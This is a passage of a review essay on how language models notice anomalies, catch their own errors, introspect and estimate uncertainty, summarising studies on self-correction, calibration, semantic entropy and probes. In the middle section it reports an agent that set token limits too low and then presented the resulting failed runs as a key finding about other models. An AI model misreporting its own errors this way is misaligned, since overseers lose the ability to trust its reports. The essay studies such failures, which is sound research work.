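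A false premise may be especially hard to question if it is useful. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) added unsupported statements to arithmetic problems that lacked a necessary figure. When the added statement was that a woman in the problem was born in Ohio, one model pointed out that the problem contained no financial information. When the statement instead gave a price of $3 for each item she sold, the model used it to calculate an answer of $42. This difference was smaller in larger models but appeared at every size tested.

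Accepting the price is a reasonable reading of the question, since people often supply facts by mentioning them and the model had no instruction to challenge premises. But the result suggests that models may notice missing information because they can't finish without it, and miss the problem when something fills the gap. Doctors make a similar mistake when they stop looking once they have a workable diagnosis.

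Scientific work is a longer test, in which an agent may have to abandon its own hypothesis. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 25,000 runs on tasks such as identifying unknown substances from chemical tests. In 68% of the reasoning traces analysed, the agent did not use some of the evidence it had gathered. In 26%, it revised a belief because evidence contradicted that belief.

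An agent whose first hypothesis is right may never meet a contradiction, so the 26% isn't a success rate. One of the three models under study also labelled the steps in the traces. All three, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, are older than those in Zhang and Li's experiment. In both studies, agents often left contradictory evidence unused, but in the newer one they followed it in most runs. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), agents that only planned their work ran tests but never explicitly revised a belief. They began to do so when a protocol required them to record how each result changed their beliefs.

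### Looking for trouble

Experienced weather forecasters begin a shift by looking for the problem of the day. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that scientists have a similar habit of asking what the evidence would look like if they were wrong. A model may be able to answer this question when asked without having the habit of asking it.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to useful information they have no reason to expect. They placed a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to find it. On one set of computer tasks, agents came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. On another set, gpt-oss-120b saw a description of a command that would return the whole solution in 97.5% of runs and used the command in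 0.5%.

The researchers counted only whether agents interacted with the solution, so their figures can't separate agents that failed to notice it from any that noticed it but left it alone because using it looked like cheating. The rate of interaction still depended heavily on the set-up. On the first set of tasks, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it found when it reasoned briefly and 46% when it reasoned at length. Agents with an extra editing tool investigated less, perhaps because they went straight to using the tool. Agents instructed to examine every file they found had the highest rate.

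Asking a model to look for problems can also produce false alarms. When Wagner told a model to check the premises of questions, it objected to 57% of the sound ones. Fox and colleagues saw the same effect with medical texts, half of which contained an error. They added an instruction to check for missing information, although none of the errors was an omission. The model then caught 96.8% of the flawed texts, up from 87.8%, but it also flagged 72.9% of the correct ones, up from 52.8%. In signal detection terms, the instruction lowered the model's criterion without improving its sensitivity.

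Stronger instructions can also change the kind of mistake models make. *PremiseSQL* (2026) tested models on database questions with flawed premises. When told more forcefully to criticise the question, the models silently filled in missing details less often, but more of their remaining errors came from reading too much into limited evidence.

A test can easily alert a model to the anomaly it is meant to notice. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), three small models disagreed about whether a rare failure was anomalous when nobody pointed it out, but all three called it anomalous when told that a failure had just occurred. A test that does this can't show what the model would notice in ordinary work.

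A skilled nurse is alert to particular babies for particular reasons, which keeps false alarms down. Language models become more alert when told to be, but there is little evidence so far that they direct this alertness well on their own. Some of the information they would need may already be in the network. Wagner used the classifier of internal activity to mark suspect questions and gave the instruction to check premises only for those, which tripled the share of objections that were justified.

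## Can language models detect their own errors?

Many language models correct a mistake in a user's message but not the same mistake in their own reply. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) demonstrated this with errors as simple as "1 + 1 is 3." When the user's message contained that statement, a model explained that the answer is 2. When Tsui inserted it into the model's own reply and let the model continue, the model ended its turn without comment.

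### The same error in two places

Tsui tested 14 openly available models on about 2,000 problems containing errors of this kind. None of the models reasoned at length before answering. Some problems were trivial sums, others were longer calculations with a wrong step, and a third group contained real mistakes that language models had made when solving mathematics problems. Each error appeared once in the user's message and once in the model's reply, with everything else the same.

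The self-correction blind spot measures how much less often a model reaches the right answer when an error is in its own reply than when the same error is in a user's message. A model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in users' messages, but from only 20 of the same errors in its own replies, has a blind spot of 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The average for the 14 models was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a leading commercial model at the time, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

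A model that corrects an error in a user's message evidently knows enough to correct it, so ignorance can't explain why it corrects the same error less often in its own reply. But the two cases differ in the error's position in the conversation as well as its apparent author. A user's message calls for a response, while a model whose own reply already ends with "the answer is 3" can stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of authorship and position.

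The difference is visible in the network's internal activity. In two small models, Tsui calculated the average difference in activity at the end of each error between the two positions. When the error was in the model's own reply, subtracting that average from the activity made the models correct more errors, although the text hadn't changed. A random adjustment of the same size mostly had no effect.

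Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own replies. When Tsui added "Wait", it recovered from 86.8%, slightly more than the 84.3% with its reasoning mode on. The word suggests there might be an error but doesn't identify it. Tsui thinks the models may have learned from ordinary text that writers who say "wait" tend to reconsider. Every answer in the test was wrong, so these results don't show how often the word would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

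Tsui traces the blind spot to training. Developers teach models to respond using example answers, and people who write such answers rarely leave their mistakes in. In most of the collections Tsui examined, the typical example had no words such as "wait" or "hmm". The typical example had 30 such words in one large collection of reasoning traces and 170 in another. Training one small model on about 5,300 reasoning traces cut its blind spot by 76%, and models trained by their developers to reason at length had little or none. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to current models that reason before answering.

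In all these tests, the errors came from outside the model. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They evidently knew enough to catch those, but it isn't clear whether they could have caught the rest.

The models in Tsui's main tests hadn't generated the errors, so generation can't explain the 64.5%, although *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) treats the main puzzle as why generating a token suppresses a model's ability to detect an error in it. When models had generated the errors themselves, presenting the errors as someone else's helped much less. Whatever made the answer seem right the first time probably still makes it seem right on a second reading, which is also the difficulty for the pilot who mishears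 "left" as "right".

### Is this fixation?

A model that doesn't correct its own error is a little like a fixated person, and moving the error into a user's message is a little like bringing in someone new. Tsui also tested whether each model did better with the same errors when they seemed to be someone else's, a comparison missing from the trainee nurse's case.

However, a fixated person holds on to an assessment by explaining away new evidence, whereas Tsui's models had not assessed the errors inserted into their replies and received no further evidence. A fixated team also tends to need a newcomer who can see what is wrong, but the word "Wait" was often enough for the models. They seem to have failed to start checking, much like the airline crews who skipped checks they knew how to do.

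An agent tested by Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, behaved more like a fixated person. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra, while running a small experiment on other models, set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. The agent presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

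The agent noticed the anomaly and put the missing answers at the centre of its report, but it explained them without attributing them to its own set-up. Similarly, the nurses in the 1962 hospital study could attribute the effects of a wrong dose to illness. An error can produce a visible anomaly and still go undetected if the person or model that made it attributes the anomaly to something else.

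### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

A model that can't correct its errors would still be more useful if it could identify which of its answers were likely to be wrong. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models for this ability with 524 questions, drawing on Nelson and Narens's distinction between monitoring and control.

The questions formed six tasks. In the first five, the models learned categories of invented objects, judged factual claims, worked out what people meant or believed, interpreted ambiguous passages and compared quantities such as 0.000999 and 0.00100. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it was right. In the sixth, the model first chose whether to answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint and earn at most half credit, or decline and receive a quarter.

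Cacioli's main measure is the share of wrong answers a model withdraws minus the share of right answers it withdraws. A model that withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones scores 30 points. A model that withdraws all of its answers or none of them scores zero, so general caution doesn't raise the score.

The models differed widely. Four Gemini models and one Qwen model kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers in each of the first five tasks, although it got full marks in four of them. Eight models scored at least 15 points on average, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 39.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with 31.6. GPT-5.4 scored 27.9. These eight could to some extent tell their wrong answers from their right ones, at least when asked.

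Cacioli interprets the behaviour of the models that kept everything as consistent with monitoring without control. But a model with no monitoring would also keep everything, so this experiment can't distinguish between the two.

The scores of the most accurate models also depend on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 86 of 88 questions right on comparing quantities and scored 93 points on that task. It withdrew both wrong answers and about 7% of the right ones. Without that task, its average would fall from 39.4 to 26 points. Cacioli asked each question only once, so a second run could easily change these figures.

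The ranking by accuracy was almost unrelated to the ranking by this measure, with a correlation of 0.16, although Cacioli describes one as roughly the reverse of the other. A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it can pick out its own errors. Larger models weren't consistently better at this either. On the factual claims, the score rose with size among the GPT-5.4 models, fell among the Qwen models and stayed about the same among the Gemma models.

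Six of the learning questions had tempting wrong answers, and 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet on every one. As with the guess about Julie's university grade, nothing seems to have prompted them to reconsider. Six questions are too few to estimate how common such errors are, but they show that a model can detect its errors reasonably well overall and still miss a whole class of them.

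In the sixth task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 chose to answer directly 98.6% of the time. Cacioli also concludes from this that the models can judge their answers afterwards but don't use that ability to plan ahead. The scoring may be a simpler explanation, because a hint could never earn more than half credit. Answering directly was therefore the best choice whenever a model had a better than even chance of being right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 91% of the available credit, so it had little reason to choose another option.

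In the first five tasks, the question about withdrawing an answer also gives the model a reason to reconsider, much as "Wait" does. A model with a high score can therefore find some of its errors when asked, but it may not look for them in ordinary use.

### Injected concepts

A model can sometimes find a mistake by rereading its answer, as any other reader could. Introspection in a stronger sense would mean detecting something about its internal state that the text doesn't reveal. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested for this in 2025 using concept injection. The experimenter finds a pattern of internal activity that represents a concept and adds it to the model's activity while the model reads a prompt unrelated to that concept. In the prompt, the experimenter tells the model that a researcher injects "thoughts" into its "mind" on some trials, and asks what it detects. Claude models reported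 a fair number of the injections and seldom reported one when there was none.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that nothing in the text could have revealed the injections, but they question what the models had detected. In Lindsey's experiment, only the trials with an injection were unusual. A model that detected only that something was odd would therefore give the same answers as one that detected that someone had altered its internal activity.

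To distinguish between these possibilities, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. This makes the situation odd and pushes the model towards the concept, but the researchers don't directly alter the network's activity.

When the models could report only an injection or nothing unusual, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B showed the same pattern as Claude on the original trials, and Llama-3.1-70B did substantially better than Claude had. Both models also often reported an injection when only the prompt was odd, but this mistake wasn't very serious because they had no way to report an odd prompt. When given a third option for odd prompts, Llama-3.1-70B performed close to chance and tended to report injections, while Qwen-3-32B mostly reported nothing unusual. Gemma-3-27B,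 which had also largely reproduced the original result, failed this three-option test too. These results suggest that the models could detect that something was odd but couldn't identify the oddity as internal.

The models may also not know what the oddity is. Singh and colleagues cite Lederman and Mahowald (2026), who argue that models can detect an injection without being able to identify the concept. If so, the models would be like the officer in the burning house, who ordered his crew out with no idea what was going on. But he knew the trouble was in the house, while the models in these experiments couldn't reliably tell whether it was in the prompt or in themselves.

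These findings don't rule out introspection in language models. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the model Lindsey used, because it isn't available outside Anthropic. They also point out that a system might monitor its own states without knowing where a disturbance came from.

Even perfect scores wouldn't settle the question. A simple rule that reported an injection whenever the network's activity was unusually strong would often be right without representing anything about the model's thoughts. Singh and colleagues argue that researchers will also need to find the process that produces the reports. That should be easier in a language model than in a person, since researchers can observe everything the network computes.

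Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity. The model learned from examples to predict a new sentence's group, apparently by consulting its own activity. Singh and colleagues found that the models could have succeeded just by reading the sentences. In one version of the experiment, simple classifiers given only basic information about the words matched or exceeded the model's accuracy. In another, Singh and colleagues made the groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, and the model did little better than always choosing the larger group.

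Injection experiments are also limited evidence about whether models can detect ordinary mistakes. An injection disturbs the network's activity, but a network can give a wrong answer while working as usual, so a model that detected every injection might still miss most of its own mistakes. People who misjudge Julie's grade likewise have nothing unusual to detect in their thinking.

### Do language models have metacognition?

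Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that nothing inside a language model distinguishes a true continuation from a false one, and that the models lack metacognition, among other things. They say people check their errors and adjust their confidence, while the corresponding stage in a language model is "forced confidence and hallucination".

Cacioli's results are evidence against this strong version. If nothing distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, a model should withdraw both equally often, but eight of the 20 models withdrew wrong answers considerably more often than correct ones. Tsui's models could also correct many errors in their own replies after a single word of prompting. Models therefore sometimes have the information needed to detect an error, even if they don't use it.

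Nobody has yet shown that language models have a separate process for inspecting their own thinking. A model that withdraws a wrong answer may be rereading the question and answer and evaluating the answer as it would anyone else's. Some evidence suggests that models have more self-knowledge than this requires. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Binder and colleagues (2024) in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model with the same information did. But the researchers had trained the model to make such predictions, and it may have made them by working out what it would do, without monitoring anything.

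By this standard, people's self-knowledge is often less impressive than it seems. As Singh and colleagues note, psychologists have found that people invent explanations for their own behaviour and sometimes judge whether they will remember something by how familiar it feels. Showing that a model relies on similar shortcuts wouldn't prove that it lacks metacognition in the everyday sense.

Researchers disagree partly about what "metacognition" should mean. Liu and colleagues cite three studies that find behaviour resembling metacognition in language models, and three that conclude the models are still far from making useful judgements of their own confidence. All six could be right, since a model can reflect on its answers and still judge them badly. How often a model catches its errors matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on it than whether it catches them by introspection.

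### Judging their own work

Most of these experiments use short questions with one right answer. A piece of research or a chart is harder to judge because it can be free of obvious errors and still not be good enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard expected of employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when graded by hand against that standard.

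On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

The models submitted first attempts that weren't good enough. A model might do this because it hasn't checked the work, or because it has checked and found nothing wrong. The models' preference for their own output suggests that poor judgement was at least part of the problem, since they failed to recognise better work even when they could compare it with their own. Writing more drafts might not help a model with this problem, because it could still choose the worst one.

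A model's standard for good work affects both what it produces and what it prefers, so its preference for its own work may have little to do with identifying whose work it is. In Epoch AI's earlier tests, Hong and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of the organisation's graphics and asked it to design one. The model produced a graph cluttered with too much information, while a human designer produced a simple one. If a model's standard for a good graph is that it includes everything, the model will make a crowded graph and then choose it over the simple one. Another copy of the model would probably make the same choice.

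Researchers could test this by swapping the labels, so that a model sees its own work under a person's name and the person's work under the model's name. If the model still preferred its own work, the problem would lie in its standards. If it preferred whichever work carried its name, it would be favouring what it believed to be its own. That would be closer to the reverse of Tsui's finding that models correct errors more readily in a user's text.

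## What do uncertainty estimates measure?

An uncertainty estimate is a number meant to indicate how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. Researchers calculate it from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the confidence the model states when asked, the agreement among several answers to the same question, or the network's internal activity. None of these methods requires the model to decide on its own to look for a mistake, which many of the models in the previous section failed to do.

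### Calibration and discrimination

To measure calibration, researchers sort a model's answers into bins of similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and the other two terms are the share of correct answers and the average confidence in that bin. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

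Discrimination, which researchers call AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones.

Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 questions right. One states 70% confidence every time, so its ECE is 0 but its AUROC is 0.5. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that constant confidence of this kind is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which answers are wrong. The other model states 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1 and its ECE is about 0.29. This second model would be much more useful for finding errors, as long as someone had worked out that 98% from it indicates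 a wrong answer.

A model can also appear to know what it knows simply because it answers most questions correctly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and separately asked whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash got 92.7% of the questions right, and its claims about what it knew matched its results 90.7% of the time. If it had claimed to know every answer, its claims would have matched 92.7% of the time. On a measure of sensitivity that corrects for this, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68, while GPT 5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95.

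### Token probabilities

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Longer answers then look less certain just because they contain more tokens, so researchers often average the logarithms instead. They may also calculate the entropy at each position in the answer:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

The sum covers every token x that could come next. Entropy is zero if the model gives one token all the probability, and high if it spreads the probability over many tokens.

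Uncertainty estimates contain some information about errors. *Lost in Stories* (2026) measured entropy in long stories written by two models. In passages with consistency errors, average entropy was 12% higher than across the whole text for one model and 19% higher for the other. But entropy also depends on wording. A model asked for the capital of France may divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which raises entropy even though the answer is the same.

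A token's probability may mean something different when a model reasons before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3-8B network with its reasoning mode on and off. In a formula that combined six signals to predict whether an answer was right, the probability of the answer's tokens had a positive weight with reasoning off and a negative weight with it on. Althoubi suggests that the reasoning trace has already settled the answer by the time the model writes it, so the probability mostly reflects how firmly the model has committed to that answer. The other five signals may already contain the probability's useful information, so the negative weight doesn't show that the probability would mislead if used alone. In the larger Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both modes, so the reversal may not hold across models.

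### Stated confidence

Asking a model how confident it is takes little compute and works even if the developer keeps the token probabilities private. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes three ways to ask. The model can give one number with its answer, give two candidate answers with a probability for each, or divide 100% among several candidates. Dividing 100% makes the model spread its confidence across the alternatives instead of concentrating it on the answer it was already most likely to give, as a single number allows.

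ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated the Brier score. This is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a low score requires both calibration and discrimination. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always stating 25%.

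Some newer models are well calibrated even on difficult tasks. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models tried to name the author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 16.9% of the time and stated an average confidence of 14.9%. GPT-6.1 Sol was right 10.9% of the time with an average confidence of 13.9%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, however, was right about 5% of the time with an average confidence of 43%.

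Calibration on one task is a poor guide to calibration on another. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether portraits were AI-generated, and its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), it answered questions as an agent and stated about 98% confidence, but was right about 82% of the time. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a group of models at detecting false or unsupported content. The choice of dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in their overconfidence, and the choice of model for 15%.

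Stated confidence may also measure a model's commitment to its answer more than the chance that the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". In the four models that answered without reasoning, stated confidence predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. Stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the model would show the answer.

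That could happen if the models withheld every answer below some level of confidence. To check, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether a model withheld its answer, but it had almost no relation to whether the answer was right. Four reasoning models showed a similar pattern. Stated confidence therefore seems to partly reflect how ready a model is to commit to its answer, which isn't the same as evidence that the answer is right.

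### Agreement between samples

People's confidence depends heavily on whether the evidence fits together, as Kahneman and Klein argued. Researchers can directly measure a similar consistency in a language model by asking it the same question repeatedly. The software chooses tokens partly at random, so its answers can differ. The share of samples that give the most common answer is a simple measure of agreement.

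Counting identical answers works for multiple-choice questions but not for sentences that express one idea in different words. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to solve this problem, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024. The method samples several answers and uses another language model to check whether each answer implies the other. It groups those that do and calculates the entropy of the groups:

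SE = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Here p_c is the share of answers in group c.

Suppose a model reads a patient's notes ten times and names the most likely cause of the symptoms each time. Five answers mean an infection, three mean internal bleeding and two mean a drug reaction. The semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats, the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms. An even split would give 1.10, so the model's uncertainty is close to the maximum for three causes.

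For a second patient, the model diagnoses an infection in all ten answers. The semantic entropy is 0 whether the patient has an infection or is bleeding internally. The method detects inconsistent answers, so it misses a mistake that the model repeats every time.

Ten answers from one model aren't independent, because the same network produces them all from the same notes. The three signs of infection in the earlier example about a baby aren't independent either, because they always appear together. If the model has misread the notes, more samples may just repeat the misreading.

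### Steady mistakes

Language models repeat the same mistake across samples often enough to matter. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all the samples agreed on an answer, it was wrong nearly half the time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well several methods find such errors. For each question, they took a model's main answer and sampled 15 more. They called an error self-consistent if all the answers had the same meaning, and inconsistent otherwise. The methods included token probabilities, semantic entropy, P(True) and a probe. For P(True), they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability of the token "True". The probe was a small classifier that predicted errors from the network's internal activity. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two sets of questions.

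| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the self-consistent errors, because Tan and colleagues chose errors where the model's samples didn't disagree. The other methods don't compare samples, so their drop in performance is more informative. It suggests that a self-consistent error also looks much like a correct answer in the model's token probabilities and, to a lesser extent, in its internal activity. The models were small and are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

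These methods still predict errors well on average. Althoubi sampled eight answers to each question from eight models, and the entropy of the answers had an average AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a method based on meaning had the highest AUROC for 11 of 12 models that handle both images and text. This is probably partly because a question often has one right answer and many wrong ones, so when a model doesn't know the answer, its answers tend to vary.

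An uncertainty estimate can have a high average score and still miss many errors. Suppose a model gives 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, and its samples fully agree on 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. An answer with full agreement is then right 87.5% of the time, and one without it only 25% of the time, so agreement is worth measuring. The AUROC is 0.80, close to the real results. But 90 of the 300 errors have full agreement, and agreement doesn't distinguish them from the 630 right answers that also have it.

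Reasoning may make models more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B to the same mathematics problem matched 38% of the time with reasoning off and 51% with it on. Althoubi found an increase in all ten such comparisons. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the AUROC of agreement fell only slightly. But eight matching answers from a reasoning model don't prove that the answer is correct.

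### Probes

To make a probe, researchers collect answers they know to be right or wrong and record the network's activity for each one. They then fit a formula such as

c = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers describing the activity, w and b are the weights the probe learns, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) extends this to reasoning traces, using a probe to estimate after each step whether the final answer will be right.

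Probes did best on the steady mistakes in the table. They also do well on common misconceptions, which models have often learned from people and repeat confidently. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.92 on a set of questions about such misconceptions, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy.

A probe may mostly pick up information that is also in the output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first predicted errors from everything outside the network's activity, including the question, the answer's text, token probabilities and repeated samples. Adding a probe of Llama-3.1-8B raised the AUROC by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions and by only 0.004 on a task where the model had to recall the codes for security weaknesses. There was very little room for improvement on the codes task, so the 0.004 gain is weak evidence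 about probes in general. Even a probe that adds no new information can be worth using, because it needs only one answer, while repeated sampling needs several.

Tan and colleagues improved detection by having a second model read the answer and adding a probe of that model's activity. On self-consistent errors, this raised the AUROC of the probes in the table to between 0.79 and 0.88. It probably helped because different models make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had made a self-consistent error. Like fresh eyes in a control room, the second model usually hasn't made the first one's mistake. *Grounding Probes* (2026) notes that a probe fitted to one model can't be applied to another, so researchers have to train a new probe for each model whose activity they read.

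### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the situation

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) states that most research on uncertainty in language models addresses only uncertainty about the answer, given the input. That uncertainty may not change if the input is misleading or the model has misunderstood the situation.

Suppose the trainee nurse, who thought the baby was cold, had asked a model how far to turn up the incubator. Ten answers might split between half a degree and one degree. Semantic entropy would measure doubt about the setting, but the more important question was whether the baby was merely cold. If three answers suggested an infection instead, the entropy would rise, but it would rise by the same amount if those three had suggested two degrees. Sampling can therefore reflect a mistaken assumption in the question only if some answers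 depart from it, and the score doesn't show that this is why it rose.

Misleading material can lead a model to interpret a question the same way in every sample. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) identifies cases in which a model strongly favours the right answer on its own, but gives the same kind of wrong answer every time it reads a distracting passage. Comparing answers with and without the passage would reveal the conflict, but sampling more answers with the passage would not.

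Sampling can similarly fail to detect that something is missing. If a model summarises a consultation ten times and mentions the patient's allergy in only five summaries, the summaries fall into different groups and the entropy rises. If it leaves the allergy out every time, the omission doesn't raise the entropy. Nor does the entropy rise if a nurse forgot to record the allergy, because every summary is based on the same incomplete notes.

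Token probabilities can register an odd word in the input as high surprisal, with the limits described earlier. The probabilities of the answer's tokens mainly measure the model's uncertainty about what to write. In Wagner's experiment, these probabilities barely differed between questions with false premises and sound questions.

There is little evidence that stated confidence reliably reflects an anomaly, a mistaken frame or a missing event, although it could in principle, since a model can consider the whole situation before it gives a number. In the conversations studied in *Not One Belief* (2026), stated confidence changed mostly in one model, and it followed the number of turns rather than the evidence. P(True) hardly changed when someone repeated the question or agreed with the answer, but it responded when someone contradicted the answer. A contradiction is one kind of anomaly, but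 it is easy to notice because someone has stated it.

A probe can learn to detect whatever its training examples are labelled for. Wagner's classifiers recognised some false premises because Wagner had trained them on questions with and without such premises. A probe for missing events would likewise need examples of missing events. Probes are therefore the most promising of these methods for anomalies that researchers can anticipate, but less promising for anomalies that nobody has thought to label. A probe trained only on right and wrong answers measures the risk of error without identifying the cause.

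What to do about uncertainty depends on its cause. Lin and colleagues point out that an ambiguous question calls for clarification, while missing knowledge calls for looking something up. Either cause can produce the same split among ten sampled answers.

### Unfamiliar questions

People often want an uncertainty estimate most when a question is unlike those used to test the model. In Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues' *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 unsolved conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and estimated its chance for each. The researchers excluded 13 after checking them, and the model attempted the other 87. Its estimates predicted which ones it would settle with an AUROC of 0.714. The conjectures were probably harder to rank because the model had already left out those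 it thought it was unlikely to settle. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that its confidence can be informative even when nobody knows the answer.

On an unusual task, a model's stated confidence can also fail to indicate whether it is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to judge which answer a teenager had written. For five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when the judgement was wrong.

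Calibration seems to transfer between models less well than ranking. Althoubi fitted a formula for confidence to one family of models and applied it to others, and in most cases it still ranked their answers well. But when a formula fitted to Gemma models was applied to Olmo models, the expected calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a formula fitted to Olmo. Someone who trusts every answer above 90% confidence would need to recheck that threshold for each new model.

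An uncertainty estimate can have low discrimination because the model is guessing, not because the estimate is faulty. On a set of difficult science questions with four options, Gemma-3-12B was right 38.6% of the time. Althoubi calculated that if it knew some answers and guessed the rest, more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses. No estimate based on the model's output could separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so the highest possible AUROC would be 0.735. Agreement reached 0.605, which is much closer to that limit than to 1.

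### Long agent tasks

An agent may need to judge its progress long before it has an answer. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on research tasks that allowed up to 80 uses of a search engine and web pages, and had them state their confidence at every step. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the end, but no method they tested exceeded 0.60 halfway through.

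The agents' final confidence ranked runs well but was poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.34. Calibration was worse halfway through the runs, when average confidence was 77% but only 31% of the runs would succeed.

The agents often changed direction. On one set of tasks, 87% of runs included at least one explicit switch, and confidence became much more informative after the last switch. An agent may rightly doubt its current search and still succeed by trying another. Low AUROC halfway through a run therefore shows that the agents' confidence predicted the final outcome poorly, but they may still have judged their current search correctly.

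Confidence during the run was more informative on programming tasks, where earlier actions constrain later ones and agents switch direction less often. Halfway through, its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.78 in the three models tested.

Combining an agent's confidence in each step doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent has to find a customer's record and then update it, and it correctly puts the chance of success at 50% for each step. Multiplying these gives 25% for the whole task. But if both steps succeed whenever the agent has the right customer and fail otherwise, the true chance is 50%. Lin and colleagues use a similar example to prove that perfect calibration at every step doesn't guarantee calibration for the task. In their tests of four models on runs of up to 50 steps, stated confidence didn't consistently beat a simple prediction based on the number of steps taken.

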